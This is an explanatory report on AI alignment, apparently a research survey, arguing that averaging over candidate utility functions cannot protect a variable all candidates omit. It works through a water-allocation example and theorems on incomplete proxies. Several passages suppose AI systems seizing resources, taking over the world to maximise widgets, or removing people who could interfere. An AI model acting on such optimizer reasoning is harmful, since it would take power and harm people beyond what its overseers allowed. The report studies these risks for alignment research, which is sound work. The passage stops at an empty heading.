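# Variables and unvisited regions that every hypothesis about human values neglects

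## What is a value posterior, and what can be left out of it?

A utility function assigns a number to every state of the world, with higher numbers for better states. Decision theorists use such functions to work out what a rational agent should do when it is unsure how its actions will turn out. For each act, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. This total is the act's expected utility, according to the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, and the agent picks the act with the highest total. In much of artificial intelligence, engineers likewise write down an objective, often called a reward function, and build a machine that maximizes it.

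Human values are hard to write down because people care about many things, and nobody has managed to list them all with their proper weights. So the machine optimizes a proxy, a utility function that stands in for the true one. Goodhart's law is the warning that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's original wording, that a statistical pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

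In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives the example of a university department that maximizes its publication count. Research improves at first, but time is limited, and eventually the members publish many variations of the same paper, which raises the count while the research gets worse. Neth calls originality and significance "unmentioned features", meaning features that affect the true value but not the proxy.

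### Many candidates in place of one objective

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted, rather than as a final objective, and should interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The robot then holds many candidate utility functions, each a guess at what people value, and assigns each a probability. In Bayesian terms, its probabilities before seeing the evidence are a prior, and its updated probabilities are a posterior, here called a value posterior. If the robot then maximizes expected utility, it in effect maximizes the probability-weighted average of its candidates, called the posterior-mean utility.

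Current research studies this in assistance games, in which a human and a machine share a reward function that only the human knows. The robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) updates a Bayesian belief over candidate goals each time it sees the human act. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled the idea up to the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house without knowing which house the player wants. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. When the assistant made the walls too tall and the player broke one block, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other excess blocks. With the assistant's help, a simulated builder completed more of the house and needed 158 block actions instead of 200. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement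 learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, which does not encourage a model to stay uncertain about a user's goals.

The Minecraft result, however, depends on every goal in the game being an arrangement of blocks on a small grid, which ensures that the assistant can represent the true goal. The assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses is called realizability. Nobody knows how to check this assumption for human values, and having many hypotheses doesn't help if they all leave out the same thing.

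### Linear feature rewards and the water example

The simplest candidates to study are weighted sums. Take some measurable aspects of a state s, called features, and write them as a list φ(s). Give each feature a weight, and write the weights as a list w. A linear feature reward is then

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

For a robot carrying a coffee cup, the features might be how upright the cup is and how far it stays from a laptop. Uncertainty about values becomes uncertainty about w. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, defend the linear form as computationally tractable and easy to interpret, and add that designers can put any nonlinearity into the features, a point they take from earlier work by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell.

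This report uses a small example from here on. An agent divides 12 units of water among crops (x), industry (y) and a river (z). No share can be negative, and the water starts evenly split at (4, 4, 4). The agent has three candidate utility functions.

| Utility function | Probability | Weight on crops | Weight on industry | Weight on river |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + y | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| x + 2y | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
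| x + y | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| True value: x + y + 3z | not a candidate | 1 | 1 | 3 |

How would evidence move these probabilities? By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a weight vector is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gave to what the person did. That requires a model of the person. For comparisons between two options, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of picking option A over option B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the reward of A minus the reward of B. (Their model of demonstrations is similar: people tend to produce behaviour with high reward, but noisily.)

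Suppose the person is offered a choice between (5, 3, 4) and the starting split (4, 4, 4), and picks the first, which has more water for crops. Under 2x + y that option is better by 1, so the model gives the choice a probability of 0.73. Under x + 2y it is worse by 1, so the probability is 0.27, and under x + y the two options are equal, so it is 0.5. Multiplying by these probabilities and rescaling moves the posterior from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to roughly (0.67, 0.15, 0.18). Shi and Knox use a stricter version without noise, in which each answer divides the space of possible weight vectors in two and rules out one part.

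Doubling every weight in a single utility function doesn't change the choices it implies, so Shi and Knox track only the direction of w. Scale does matter when averaging over candidates, because a candidate with larger weights has more influence on the result. The water example uses the weights in the table without rescaling them.

### A variable that no candidate contains

The river is a neglected variable because it matters to people but has no weight in any candidate. More ordinary evidence does not fix this. Suppose the person chooses between (4, 4, 4) and (4, 4, 2), where the second option wastes two units of river water. All three candidates value the options equally, so each assigns either choice a probability of one half, and the posterior does not change however often the person picks the first.

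The problem gets worse when the options use all 12 units. A person with the true values who is offered (4, 5, 3) or (4, 4, 4) will probably choose (4, 4, 4) to keep more water in the river. The agent cannot represent that motive, so it takes the choice as evidence that the person puts less value on water for industry. Bayes' rule then shifts the probabilities to about (0.60, 0.16, 0.24), with most of the decrease coming from x + 2y.

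Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, identified this problem in robot arms. They point out that methods that track uncertainty estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. They have the robot also estimate how well its best hypotheses explain the human's behavior. In one test, the robot's hypotheses covered only efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop, while a simulated demonstrator instead kept the cup away from a person's body. Probability spread almost evenly over all the weight vectors, at the lowest available level of confidence, which can serve as a warning that none of the hypotheses fits well. In the water example, the corresponding warning would be a person who picks the fuller river twenty times out of twenty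 when every hypothesis implied about ten.

An agent that checks how well its hypotheses explain human input can still fail to detect a missing variable. As Bobu and colleagues acknowledge, a robot may explain the input tolerably well with the features it has and attribute the rest to noise, and a richer set of hypotheses makes this more likely. The check also requires input that bears on the missing variable. If nobody ever gives the agent a choice that affects the river, leaving the river out of its hypotheses will not make any input harder to explain.

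### A variable whose weights cancel

In another version of the example, the agent knows about the river but not whether more water in it is good (fish) or bad (floods). It gives probability one half to a river weight of +3 and one half to −3, whatever the weights on crops and industry. The average river weight is 0, so the posterior-mean utility is the same as if the river had never been on the list.

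Something similar happens in robot learning. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who teaches a robot to carry coffee across a cluttered table, concentrating on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions. The cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell from the demonstrations whether the person was indifferent to the laptop or just too busy to attend to it, because if the person paid no attention to a feature, every possible weight on it fits the data equally well. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the same group deliberately gives such features a flat prior centred on zero.

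In their experiments, Merker and colleagues scored each method by ranking robot motions under its posterior mean and checking the true reward of the top 20. Their detector sometimes wrongly flagged a well-taught feature as unclear, which reset the feature's average weight to zero. The robot then made worse choices until it had received enough answers to replace the lost information.

Still, an agent can deal with a cancelled variable much more easily than a missing one, because its candidates disagree about the cancelled one. In the modified water example, they differ by 6 for every unit of river water, so an agent that looks at the spread of its candidates as well as their average will notice the disagreement. It can also ask questions about the variable. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* picks the comparison it expects to be most informative, and a flat prior on the unclear features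 automatically directs its comparisons to them. Averaged over 20 simulated configurations, this beat the standard method by 13.0% after five questions. However, the method takes the list of features as given, so it cannot ask about a variable that is not on the list.

### A region where no candidate has faced a test

A posterior can contain every variable that matters and still be wrong about states the evidence doesn't cover. Suppose all the comparisons so far involved between 2 and 6 units of water for crops, and a fourth candidate equals 2x + y up to x = 8 but then loses 5 for each further unit because the fields flood. This candidate fits every answer as well as 2x + y does. Only the prior, which the designer supplies, separates the two. States outside the range of the evidence, or with combinations of features unlike any in it, make up an unvisited region. The robot in *Inverse Reward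 Design* enters one when it meets lava after training on maps that had none.

How far agreement on old cases carries over to new ones depends on the form of the true reward function. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the true reward is linear in the chosen features, a fairly small number of well-chosen comparisons can in principle determine it everywhere. Without that assumption, agreement on the compared behaviours doesn't guarantee agreement on others. In practice, we generally don't know whether the assumption holds.

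An agent that acted much as people already do might never stray into such a region, but optimization makes straying likely. According to *AISC team report* (2023), from a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, the best-looking actions usually lie away from the regions where designers have plenty of data. If the agent's list includes the flooding candidate, it is warned by the disagreement among its candidates once x passes 8. If all its candidates simply extend their straight lines, it gets no warning, because they share a blind spot and their agreement about the new region reflects only how somebody wrote them down.

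### The puzzle

The original example has three candidates and no weight on the river. The starting split has a true value of 4 + 4 + 12 = 20. Moving a unit from the river to crops or industry loses 3 in true value and gains back 1. The agent knows none of this, but it is unsure which candidate is right and gives its favourite only a 50% chance.

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that an agent which properly accounts for all our uncertainty about values would no longer have a Goodhart problem. Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, was unconvinced. A weighted mixture of roughly right utility functions is itself only a roughly right utility function, so it is unclear why optimizing it hard would be safe. In reply, Armstrong agreed that his argument needs realizability, meaning that the true values must be among the candidates, and hoped to secure it by making the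 set of candidates so large that nothing could be missing. *AISC team report* takes a position between the two. It argues that maximizing average utility under an ideal belief about values is the best an agent can do, but that a real agent has only an estimate of that belief, and the estimate is itself a proxy.

The agent in the example maximizes the average of its three candidates, weighted by their probabilities. The river starts with 4 of the 12 units. How many of those 4 will stay in the river because the agent is uncertain?

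## Why does averaging not protect a variable that every hypothesis ignores?

The uncertain agent leaves no water in the river. The average weight is 0.5·2 + 0.3·1 + 0.2·1 = 1.5 on crops, 0.5·1 + 0.3·2 + 0.2·1 = 1.3 on industry, and 0 on the river. The posterior-mean utility is therefore 1.5x + 1.3y, which is highest when all the water goes to crops, so the agent chooses (12, 0, 0). This choice raises posterior-mean utility, which the agent maximizes, from 11.2 to 18, but lowers the true value, x + y + 3z, from 20 to 12.

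The agent's uncertainty affects only whether the water goes to crops or industry. If the probabilities were 0.2 for 2x + y, 0.6 for x + 2y and 0.2 for x + y, all the water would go to industry instead, and the river would still lose its 4 units.

### The proof

Describe each state of the world as a pair (v, z), where z is the neglected variable and v stands for everything else. If no candidate depends on z, we can write each candidate Uᵢ(v, z) as a function uᵢ(v). The average is then

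Σ pᵢ Uᵢ(v, z) = Σ pᵢ uᵢ(v),

and the right-hand side does not contain z. The argument works for any probabilities, any number of candidates, and candidates of any shape. An agent with 10^400 hypotheses is no better off than an agent with three if all 10^400 ignore the river.

For linear feature rewards, the average of wᵢ·φ is E[w]·φ, where E[w] is the list of average weights, so a variable with zero weight in every hypothesis also has zero weight in the average. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses this identity to prove that a robot unsure of its owner's preferences does best by acting on the posterior mean of the weights. That proof treats each decision separately. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) has a version for agents that plan over many steps, adapted from a 2007 result by Ramachandran and Amir. It shows that a plan is optimal for the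 uncertain agent exactly when it is optimal for the average reward function, so planning further ahead doesn't give the river any weight either.

A variable can still matter to the agent indirectly. If next year's crops need a flowing river, an agent that plans for next year has a reason to leave some water in it, even though no hypothesis includes the river. But it will leave only as much as the crops need, even if the fish need more.

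### Rules other than the average

Replacing the average with a more careful way to combine the candidates would not protect a variable that all of them ignore. In the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, one reader brings up Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament, in which delegates for the different candidates debate and vote. Demski mentions a weighted product, in which the agent raises each candidate's score to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. Under that rule, the agent never gains by driving one candidate's score to zero for the sake of the others.

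Neither rule protects a variable that no candidate contains. Suppose the agent rates each state s by some function F(U₁(s), …, Uₙ(s)) of the candidates' scores. If two states differ only in how much water the river has, every candidate scores them equally, so F gives them the same rating, whether F is a minimum, a median, a product or a count of votes. The table applies several rules to the water example.

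| Rule | Allocation (crops, industry, river) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | (12, 0, 0) | 12 |
| Highest worst-case score | any split of 12 between crops and industry | 12 |
| Highest median of the three scores | (6, 6, 0) | 12 |
| Pairwise votes, weighted by probability | (12, 0, 0) | 12 |
| Highest weighted product | (10.5, 1.5, 0) | 12 |
| Pick one candidate at random and maximize it | (12, 0, 0), (0, 12, 0) or a mixture | 12 |

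In the worst-case row, the cautious agent just maximizes x + y because x + y is never larger than either of the other two candidates.

The proof shows only that the agent is indifferent to the river, which isn't enough to drain it. The river empties because there are only 12 units of water, and every candidate gives a higher score when a unit moves from the river to crops. All the rules in the table prefer an option that every candidate scores higher. A rule without this property can leave some water in the river. For example, if the agent maximizes the average score minus twice the variance of the candidates' scores, it chooses roughly (4.2, 4.6, 3.2), because more water for crops and industry would make those scores differ more. This rule still places no value on the river, so if the agent could just as easily spill the remaining 3.2 units on the ground, it would have no reason not to.

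The proof also doesn't cover rules that use something besides the scores, such as how far a plan departs from what people already do.

### Why more evidence does not help

The true function x + y + 3z is not on the agent's list, which amounts to giving it a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, so the probability stays at zero no matter what the agent observes. Evidence can only move probability among the functions already listed.

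Evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis with a tiny prior, but not one with a prior of zero. Suppose the designer had listed the true function, x + y + 3z, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the person repeatedly picks (4, 4, 4) over the wasteful (4, 4, 2). The true function gives that choice a probability of 0.998 and the other candidates give it 0.5, so each choice roughly doubles the odds on the true function. Ten choices raise its probability from 0.1% to about 50%, and twenty raise it to 99.9%. If its prior had been zero, its probability would still be zero after a million choices. When Milli and colleagues argue that their robot eventually learns the true weights, they state the condition that the prior must put some probability on them.

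In the water example, the agent calculates that asking the person a question purely about the river is worth nothing, because neither answer would change its posterior or its plan. A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* argued that uncertainty protects people because asking about a plan is worth a lot if even one plausible candidate gives that plan a terrible score. But no candidate in this example scores (12, 0, 0) below the starting split.

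A commenter also suggested a condition weaker than realizability. The true values need not be on the list, as long as some listed candidate vetoes every plan that the true values would veto. This seems a sensible thing to aim for, since even a crude candidate that penalized empty rivers would supply the missing veto. (The agent would also need a decision rule that respects vetoes, and averaging isn't one.)

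### What a posterior converges to when the truth is absent

Even when none of the agent's hypotheses is true, evidence still changes its beliefs. Berk obtained the first result on how they change in 1966, according to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017). Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a much more general one in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006). Under certain conditions, as independent observations accumulate, the posterior concentrates near the available hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true process. This divergence measures how much worse the hypothesis predicts than the true process would. It is the average of log(p₀/p) over data from the true process, where p₀ is the probability the true process gives an observation and p is the probability the hypothesis gives it. Each observation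 multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it, so in the long run the odds favor the better predictor, even if both are wrong.

Suppose the person in the water example repeatedly faces two questions: (4, 5, 3) or (4, 4, 4), and (5, 4, 3) or (4, 4, 4). With the true values, the person picks (4, 4, 4) about 88% of the time in both, to keep water in the river. Answers about industry count most heavily against x + 2y, and answers about crops count most heavily against 2x + y, which leaves x + y as the least bad predictor. The agent began unsure of what people value, but after about twenty of these answers it typically gives x + y, which ignores the river, a probability above 99%.

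An agent that checked how well its hypotheses fit would notice a problem here, since x + y implies that the person will choose the fuller river only 27% of the time. The posterior alone does not reveal this problem. When a model is right and data are plentiful, a region with 95% posterior probability contains the true parameter about 95% of the time. When the model is wrong, that rate can be arbitrarily far from 95%, as *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) discusses.

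Sometimes an agent's beliefs never settle. Suppose an agent has only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 20% of the time or 80% of the time. If the coin is fair, both are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% hypothesis by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 100 tosses, an ordinary result such as 10 more heads than tails gives odds of about a million to one, and later tosses can reverse them. Demski likewise warns that beliefs may keep oscillating when the truth isn't among the hypotheses.

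Convergence to the least bad hypothesis isn't guaranteed either. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, use examples to show that it needs extra assumptions. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, ran simulations in which the best hypothesis was a flat line with a substantial prior probability. Their model assumed equal noise everywhere, but about half the data points sat exactly at the origin with no noise. As the data grew, the posterior moved to increasingly complicated models that predicted badly. Their remedy, raising the likelihood to a power below 1 (about 0.4 in one run) so that evidence counts for less, greatly improved the predictions. It would not help the river, because a hypothesis with zero prior probability still stays at zero under this rule.

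An agent whose actions determine what it observes faces a further difficulty. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that such an agent's beliefs end up near the hypotheses that best fit what it has seen, given how often it has taken each action. An agent that has emptied the river will mostly see people choosing among allocations with an empty river, and it can't learn from those choices what the river is worth.

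### When a listed variable absorbs the missing one

The least bad hypothesis sometimes predicts people's choices very well, because a listed variable moves together with the missing one. Grünwald and van Ommen note that for linear models with a fixed noise level, the closest hypothesis also has the smallest squared prediction error. Suppose the true weights on the listed variables x and y and the missing variable z are w₁, w₂ and w₃, and that in the data z is roughly a + b₁x + b₂y. Substituting this into w₁x + w₂y + w₃z gives a best-fitting weight of w₁ + w₃b₁ on x and w₂ + w₃b₂ on y. Statisticians call the added terms, w₃b₁ and w₃b₂, omitted-variable bias.

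If every option in the water example uses all 12 units, then z = 12 − x − y, so b₁ and b₂ are both −1. An agent that could put any weights on crops and industry, including negative ones, would arrive at 1 − 3 = −2 for each. The function −2x − 2y predicts every choice among such options as well as the true values do, so checking the fit would not reveal the error. The agent would even behave well, leaving all 12 units in the river, which is the best choice under the true values.

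The negative weights protected the river only while its water could not leave the region. With a pipeline that carries the water out, the agent can reach (0, 0, 0), which the function −2x − 2y scores the same as (0, 0, 12), although their true values are 0 and 36.

Bobu and colleagues found a similar confusion with real people. They asked 12 participants to guide their robot arm so that its cup of coffee stayed away from the participants' bodies, for which the robot again had no feature. Some of the paths that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other participants moved the cup straight past the laptop, and the robot's confidence dropped when it pooled all 12 demonstrations. So varied evidence can expose a false explanation, but the robot still learned nothing about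 bodies. In another example, a person pushed on the arm to keep a mug upright. A standard learning method whose only feature was distance to the table kept changing the weight on that distance, and the arm's path became noisy and oscillating.

Milli and colleagues simulated a robot whose model of human preferences can have missing or extra features. The robot receives orders from a fallible human and decides whether to follow them. If its model is right, a robot that acts on the posterior mean of the feature weights does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The simulations used a simpler estimate, the weights that make the human's orders most likely. When the model included irrelevant extra features, the robot still did better than an obedient one and eventually gained as much as it would have with the correct features. But it could do worse than an obedient robot when its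 model was missing features.

### Demski's argument and Armstrong's concession

Demski argues more broadly in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that a mixture of roughly right utility functions is only roughly right. This argument doesn't require a variable to be missing altogether. The mixture may be closer to the truth and withstand more optimization before it breaks down, but Demski regards this as a difference of degree.

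One might reply that a mixture encourages the agent to hedge and avoid anything terrible under any candidate. Demski thinks this incentive is fairly weak, because the average can accept a terrible result under one candidate in return for moderate gains under many others. The water example bears this out. Put the true function on the list with probability q and shrink the other probabilities in proportion. The average weight on the river is now 3q and the weight on crops is 1.5 − 0.5q, so the river gets water only if q is above 3/7, or about 43%. At 40% the agent takes the truth quite seriously and still drains the river completely. (Demski's rough threshold for guaranteeing the true function any consideration, without assumptions about the other candidates, is one half.)

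Armstrong replied that this all-or-nothing result depends on the true utility being roughly linear in resources. An earlier post by Armstrong, *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), gives an example with diminishing returns. People care about 5 known variables and 100 of another 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000, and each variable rises to roughly the square root of what the agent invests in it. If the agent counted only the 5 known variables, it would invest 200 in each and nothing in the rest. If it maximizes the expected average over all 105 that matter, and all variables cost the same, it invests about 67 in each known variable and 0.67 in each uncertain one. Because the first bit of investment in a variable does the most good, the agent invests something in every variable that has even a small chance of mattering.

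A 1,006th variable that is not on the list gets nothing. Armstrong notes in the same post that the example supplies the list of variables, and he asks what happens without one.

By 2021 Armstrong had a definite answer. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* defends averaging against more cautious rules, but says that the Goodhart problem will always remain if some key variables are missing. Armstrong's example is an AI whose target mentions only world GDP and human survival. "No function of these variables" will make it care about happiness or flourishing, and an average of such functions is itself a function of GDP and survival. Armstrong thinks a designer can be fairly careless about some of the numbers, as long as no variable is missing and each is in the right category. If a variable that must never fall below zero is listed as one that is merely good to have more of, the agent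 may trade it away. So Armstrong and Demski agree about the river, but disagree about how well averaging protects the variables that are included.

### The case for maximizing the average anyway

There is still a serious argument for averaging. If the agent's probability distribution captures everything we are unsure about, any other choice is worse by our own standards. *AISC team report* gives a formal version. Suppose an agent has noisy estimates of each action's utility that are right on average. If it picks the action with the highest estimate, that action will usually turn out worse than estimated, because the highest estimate is likely to be too high. If it instead maximizes the expected true utility given the estimates, and its beliefs are correct, the action it picks will on average be no worse than expected, because the expectation already corrects for the likely error.

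This reasoning is valid, but it falsely assumes that the distribution captures everything we are unsure about. Designers who write down three functions of crops and industry probably suspect that they have forgotten something, and if asked they might put the chance at 90%. The agent's distribution gives that possibility a probability of zero. The agent therefore makes the best choice for somebody who is certain that only crops and industry matter, which the designers are not.

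According to Demski, maximizing the average would be objectively right if the true utility function were a random draw from the agent's distribution. It would also be justified if the distribution exactly expressed somebody's actual uncertainty. A real system has only a prior that its designers hope is good enough. Even a prior that exactly matched the designers' beliefs might not save the river. If they had never thought of rivers and were sure that nothing mattered beyond what they had thought of, the agent would act correctly by their beliefs and the river would still end up empty.

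*AISC team report* doubts that it helps for the agent to be uncertain about its own distribution as well and average over several, because the distribution over distributions is also only an estimate and so has the same problem. Averaging also can't help in the water example if every distribution gives the river zero weight, because their average then gives it zero weight too.

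## When does optimization push an ignored variable to an extreme?

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a well-known warning about variables like the river. A system that optimizes a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result can be very bad for them. Russell wrote this as part of an online discussion of Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), an essay that treats fear of a machine takeover as a kind of religious myth.

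It isn't obvious that optimization pushes an ignored variable to an extreme, since an agent that is indifferent to a variable has no reason to move it there. Something other than the agent's preferences about that variable has to cause the change.

### Where the pressure comes from

Optimization has no tendency to raise or lower a quantity that has no connection with an agent's objective, such as the number of birds on a distant island. If it tended to lower every such quantity, it would also tend to lower the negative of each one, which means raising the quantity itself, and it can't do both.

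*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple model of optimization called a "Boltzmann optimizer", which starts with a probability for each state of the world, multiplies it by e^(k·g), and rescales. The variable g is the agent's utility for that state, and k is the agent's optimizing power. At k = 0 nothing changes, and as k grows, probability concentrates on the states with the highest g. Two states with the same g get the same multiplier, so their relative odds never change. If the number of birds is statistically independent of g at the start, its distribution stays the same however powerful the agent becomes.

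The river is different because it shares 12 units of water with crops and industry. Suppose every division of the water is equally likely at first, and the agent optimizes x + y. The river then holds 4 units on average at k = 0, about 3.3 at k = 0.1 and about 0.9 at k = 1.

Most things people care about take up land, energy, materials or somebody's time, and most other projects need the same things. Just before his remark about unconstrained variables, in a passage that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford reproduced, Russell wrote that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to acquire physical and computational resources because they help it succeed at its task. If that is right, the more capable the agent, the fewer variables will be as unconnected to its objective as the birds are.

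The pressure also depends on how unusual a state the agent wants to reach. The post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, which questions Russell's remark, describes an AI that can make 10 widgets with conventional methods, 15 with efficient ones, 30 with innovative ones, 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry, and 10^60 by taking over the world. An AI that wants as many widgets as possible has a reason to take over the world, while one that wants exactly 15 apparently doesn't need to disturb anything.

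However, the post goes on to argue that the modest target isn't safe either. Suppose the AI's utility is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, and random events make v vary. Its expected utility is then

−var(v) − (E[v] − 15)².

Once the average is 15, the AI can gain only by reducing the variance, and a variance near zero is very unusual. To get there, it might build spare capacity, take control of its suppliers, or remove people who could interfere. How far it would go depends on whether its objective penalizes such measures, and this formula doesn't.

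### A model with a shared budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out the general implications of a shared budget. In their model, a state s is a list of L attributes that people care about, each measured so that more is better. The true utility U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Increasing any attribute therefore uses up some of the budget. Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ.

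The designer gives a robot a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, with J < L. The robot then moves the world along a continuous path of feasible states to increase the proxy, which either reaches its highest feasible value or rises without limit. The model specifies nothing else about the robot, so the results don't depend on its optimization algorithm. In the water example, L is 3, J is 2, C is x + y + z − 12, and the lower bounds are zero.

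Theorem 1 covers any proxy that is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it mentions. If the robot's path settles at some state s*, then every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound in s*. The proof is by contradiction, and Neth spells it out in more detail than the original paper:

1. Suppose that in s* some unmentioned attribute k is above its lower bound.
2. Lower k by a small amount. The proxy does not change, because it does not depend on k. But C falls below zero, because C is strictly increasing in k, so part of the budget is now free.
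3. Because C is continuous, the robot can raise some mentioned attribute j by a small amount and still keep C at or below zero.
4. The proxy is now higher than it was in s*. Since s* was supposed to have the highest possible proxy value, the supposition in step 1 must be false.

In step 2, the optimizer lowers attribute k because doing so frees resources. If k used none of the budget, lowering it would free nothing and the argument would fail. If raising k freed resources, the optimizer would raise it as far as possible, by the same reasoning in reverse. So "minimum" in the theorem partly reflects how Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell set up their attributes. For example, maintaining clean air uses resources, so a robot whose proxy omits clean air drives it to its minimum, which is the same as driving pollution to its maximum.

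Neth points out that the proof requires only the proxy, not the true utility, to increase with the mentioned attributes. It therefore also covers a proxy that people chose only because it used to correlate with what they value. Suppose people care only about x but use y as the proxy because the two have always risen and fallen together. If x and y draw on the same budget, a robot that maximizes y still pushes x to its minimum.

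The theorem gives no information about how long this takes, and it doesn't show that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving the unmentioned attributes to their minimum may be optimal, since some attributes may matter so little that the best feasible state has none of them either.

### The recommender example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a harmful case, a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Because user attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The system begins with a chronological or random ranking,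 which gives high diversity and well-being. In the simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off, and then falls quickly. The same happens with every other pair of attributes, and each pair eventually leaves the designers worse off than when they started.

Suppose the attributes start at (3, 3, 6, 6), for a true utility of 18, and the proxy is the sum of only the first two, revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources into those two, it can pass through (5, 5, 5, 5), where true utility reaches its highest feasible value of 20. Anyone who stopped watching there would think the proxy was excellent. But the proxy is only 10 there and can still rise, so the system continues to about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where true utility is 14.1.

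| Attributes in the proxy | Where optimization ends | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0, 0, 0) | 10 |
| 2 | (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) | 14.1 |
| 3 | (5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0) | 17.3 |
| 4 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

Adding attributes to the proxy reduces the damage. But even with three of the four included, the designers end up slightly below their starting point of 18.

### When the loss has no limit

The loss in the recommender example is limited because squaring makes negative amounts use up resources too, so the system gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero. Theorem 2 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives conditions under which the loss can grow without limit.

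The theorem requires that for every level of true utility u, however low, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and true utility of at least u is compact. Compact here means that the set is bounded and includes its own edges. Loosely, if you change the world far enough in any direction, you reach a state that is either infeasible or has true utility below u. This condition does not involve the lower bounds on the attributes.

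The theorem states that the condition holds if and only if the following is true. For every u, every incomplete proxy of the kind in Theorem 1, and every unmentioned attribute k, there is some threshold such that, if k's lower bound is below it, optimization eventually takes true utility to u or lower. (If the proxy keeps dropping back after each rise, so that it never stays near its highest possible value, the guarantee is weaker, and true utility might recover from time to time.)

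The proof that compactness is enough extends the earlier one. Among the feasible states with utility of at least u, compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy score, m. If k is still above its lower bound in that state, the robot can lower k further and use the freed resources to increase a mentioned attribute. This raises the proxy above m, which is the maximum for states with utility of at least u. A robot that raises the proxy as far as it can must therefore end up with utility below u.

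A two-attribute example from Neth shows how the lower bound on an ignored variable affects true utility. A state (x, y) is feasible if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, the true utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. The robot therefore lowers y to its bound, even though each further decrease gains it less x. If y can't go below 0, the robot ends at about (4.25, 0), with a true utility of 4.25. With a bound of −1, it gains only another 0.04 of x, and true utility falls to about 3.3. With a bound of −10, true utility falls to about −5.7.

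Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), roughly the true utility people gain from spending a little more of the budget on it. Compactness holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the cost of each attribute always rises at some minimum rate. Diminishing returns often make averaging safer for variables on the agent's list, but here they help make the loss unlimited for variables that aren't on it. Once the mentioned attributes are plentiful, more of them adds almost no utility, but the robot keeps reducing the unmentioned ones to get more.

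Compactness fails in some worlds with constant returns. Neth gives the case where x + y can be at most 5, the true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Trading a unit of x for a unit of y always raises the true utility, so maximizing the proxy also maximizes the true utility. The water example also has constant returns and fails compactness, but the agent there did harm because the variable it neglected was the most valuable one. Compactness is needed to guarantee that every incomplete proxy leads to harm, but a particular proxy can do a lot of damage without it.

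### From a single proxy to a value posterior

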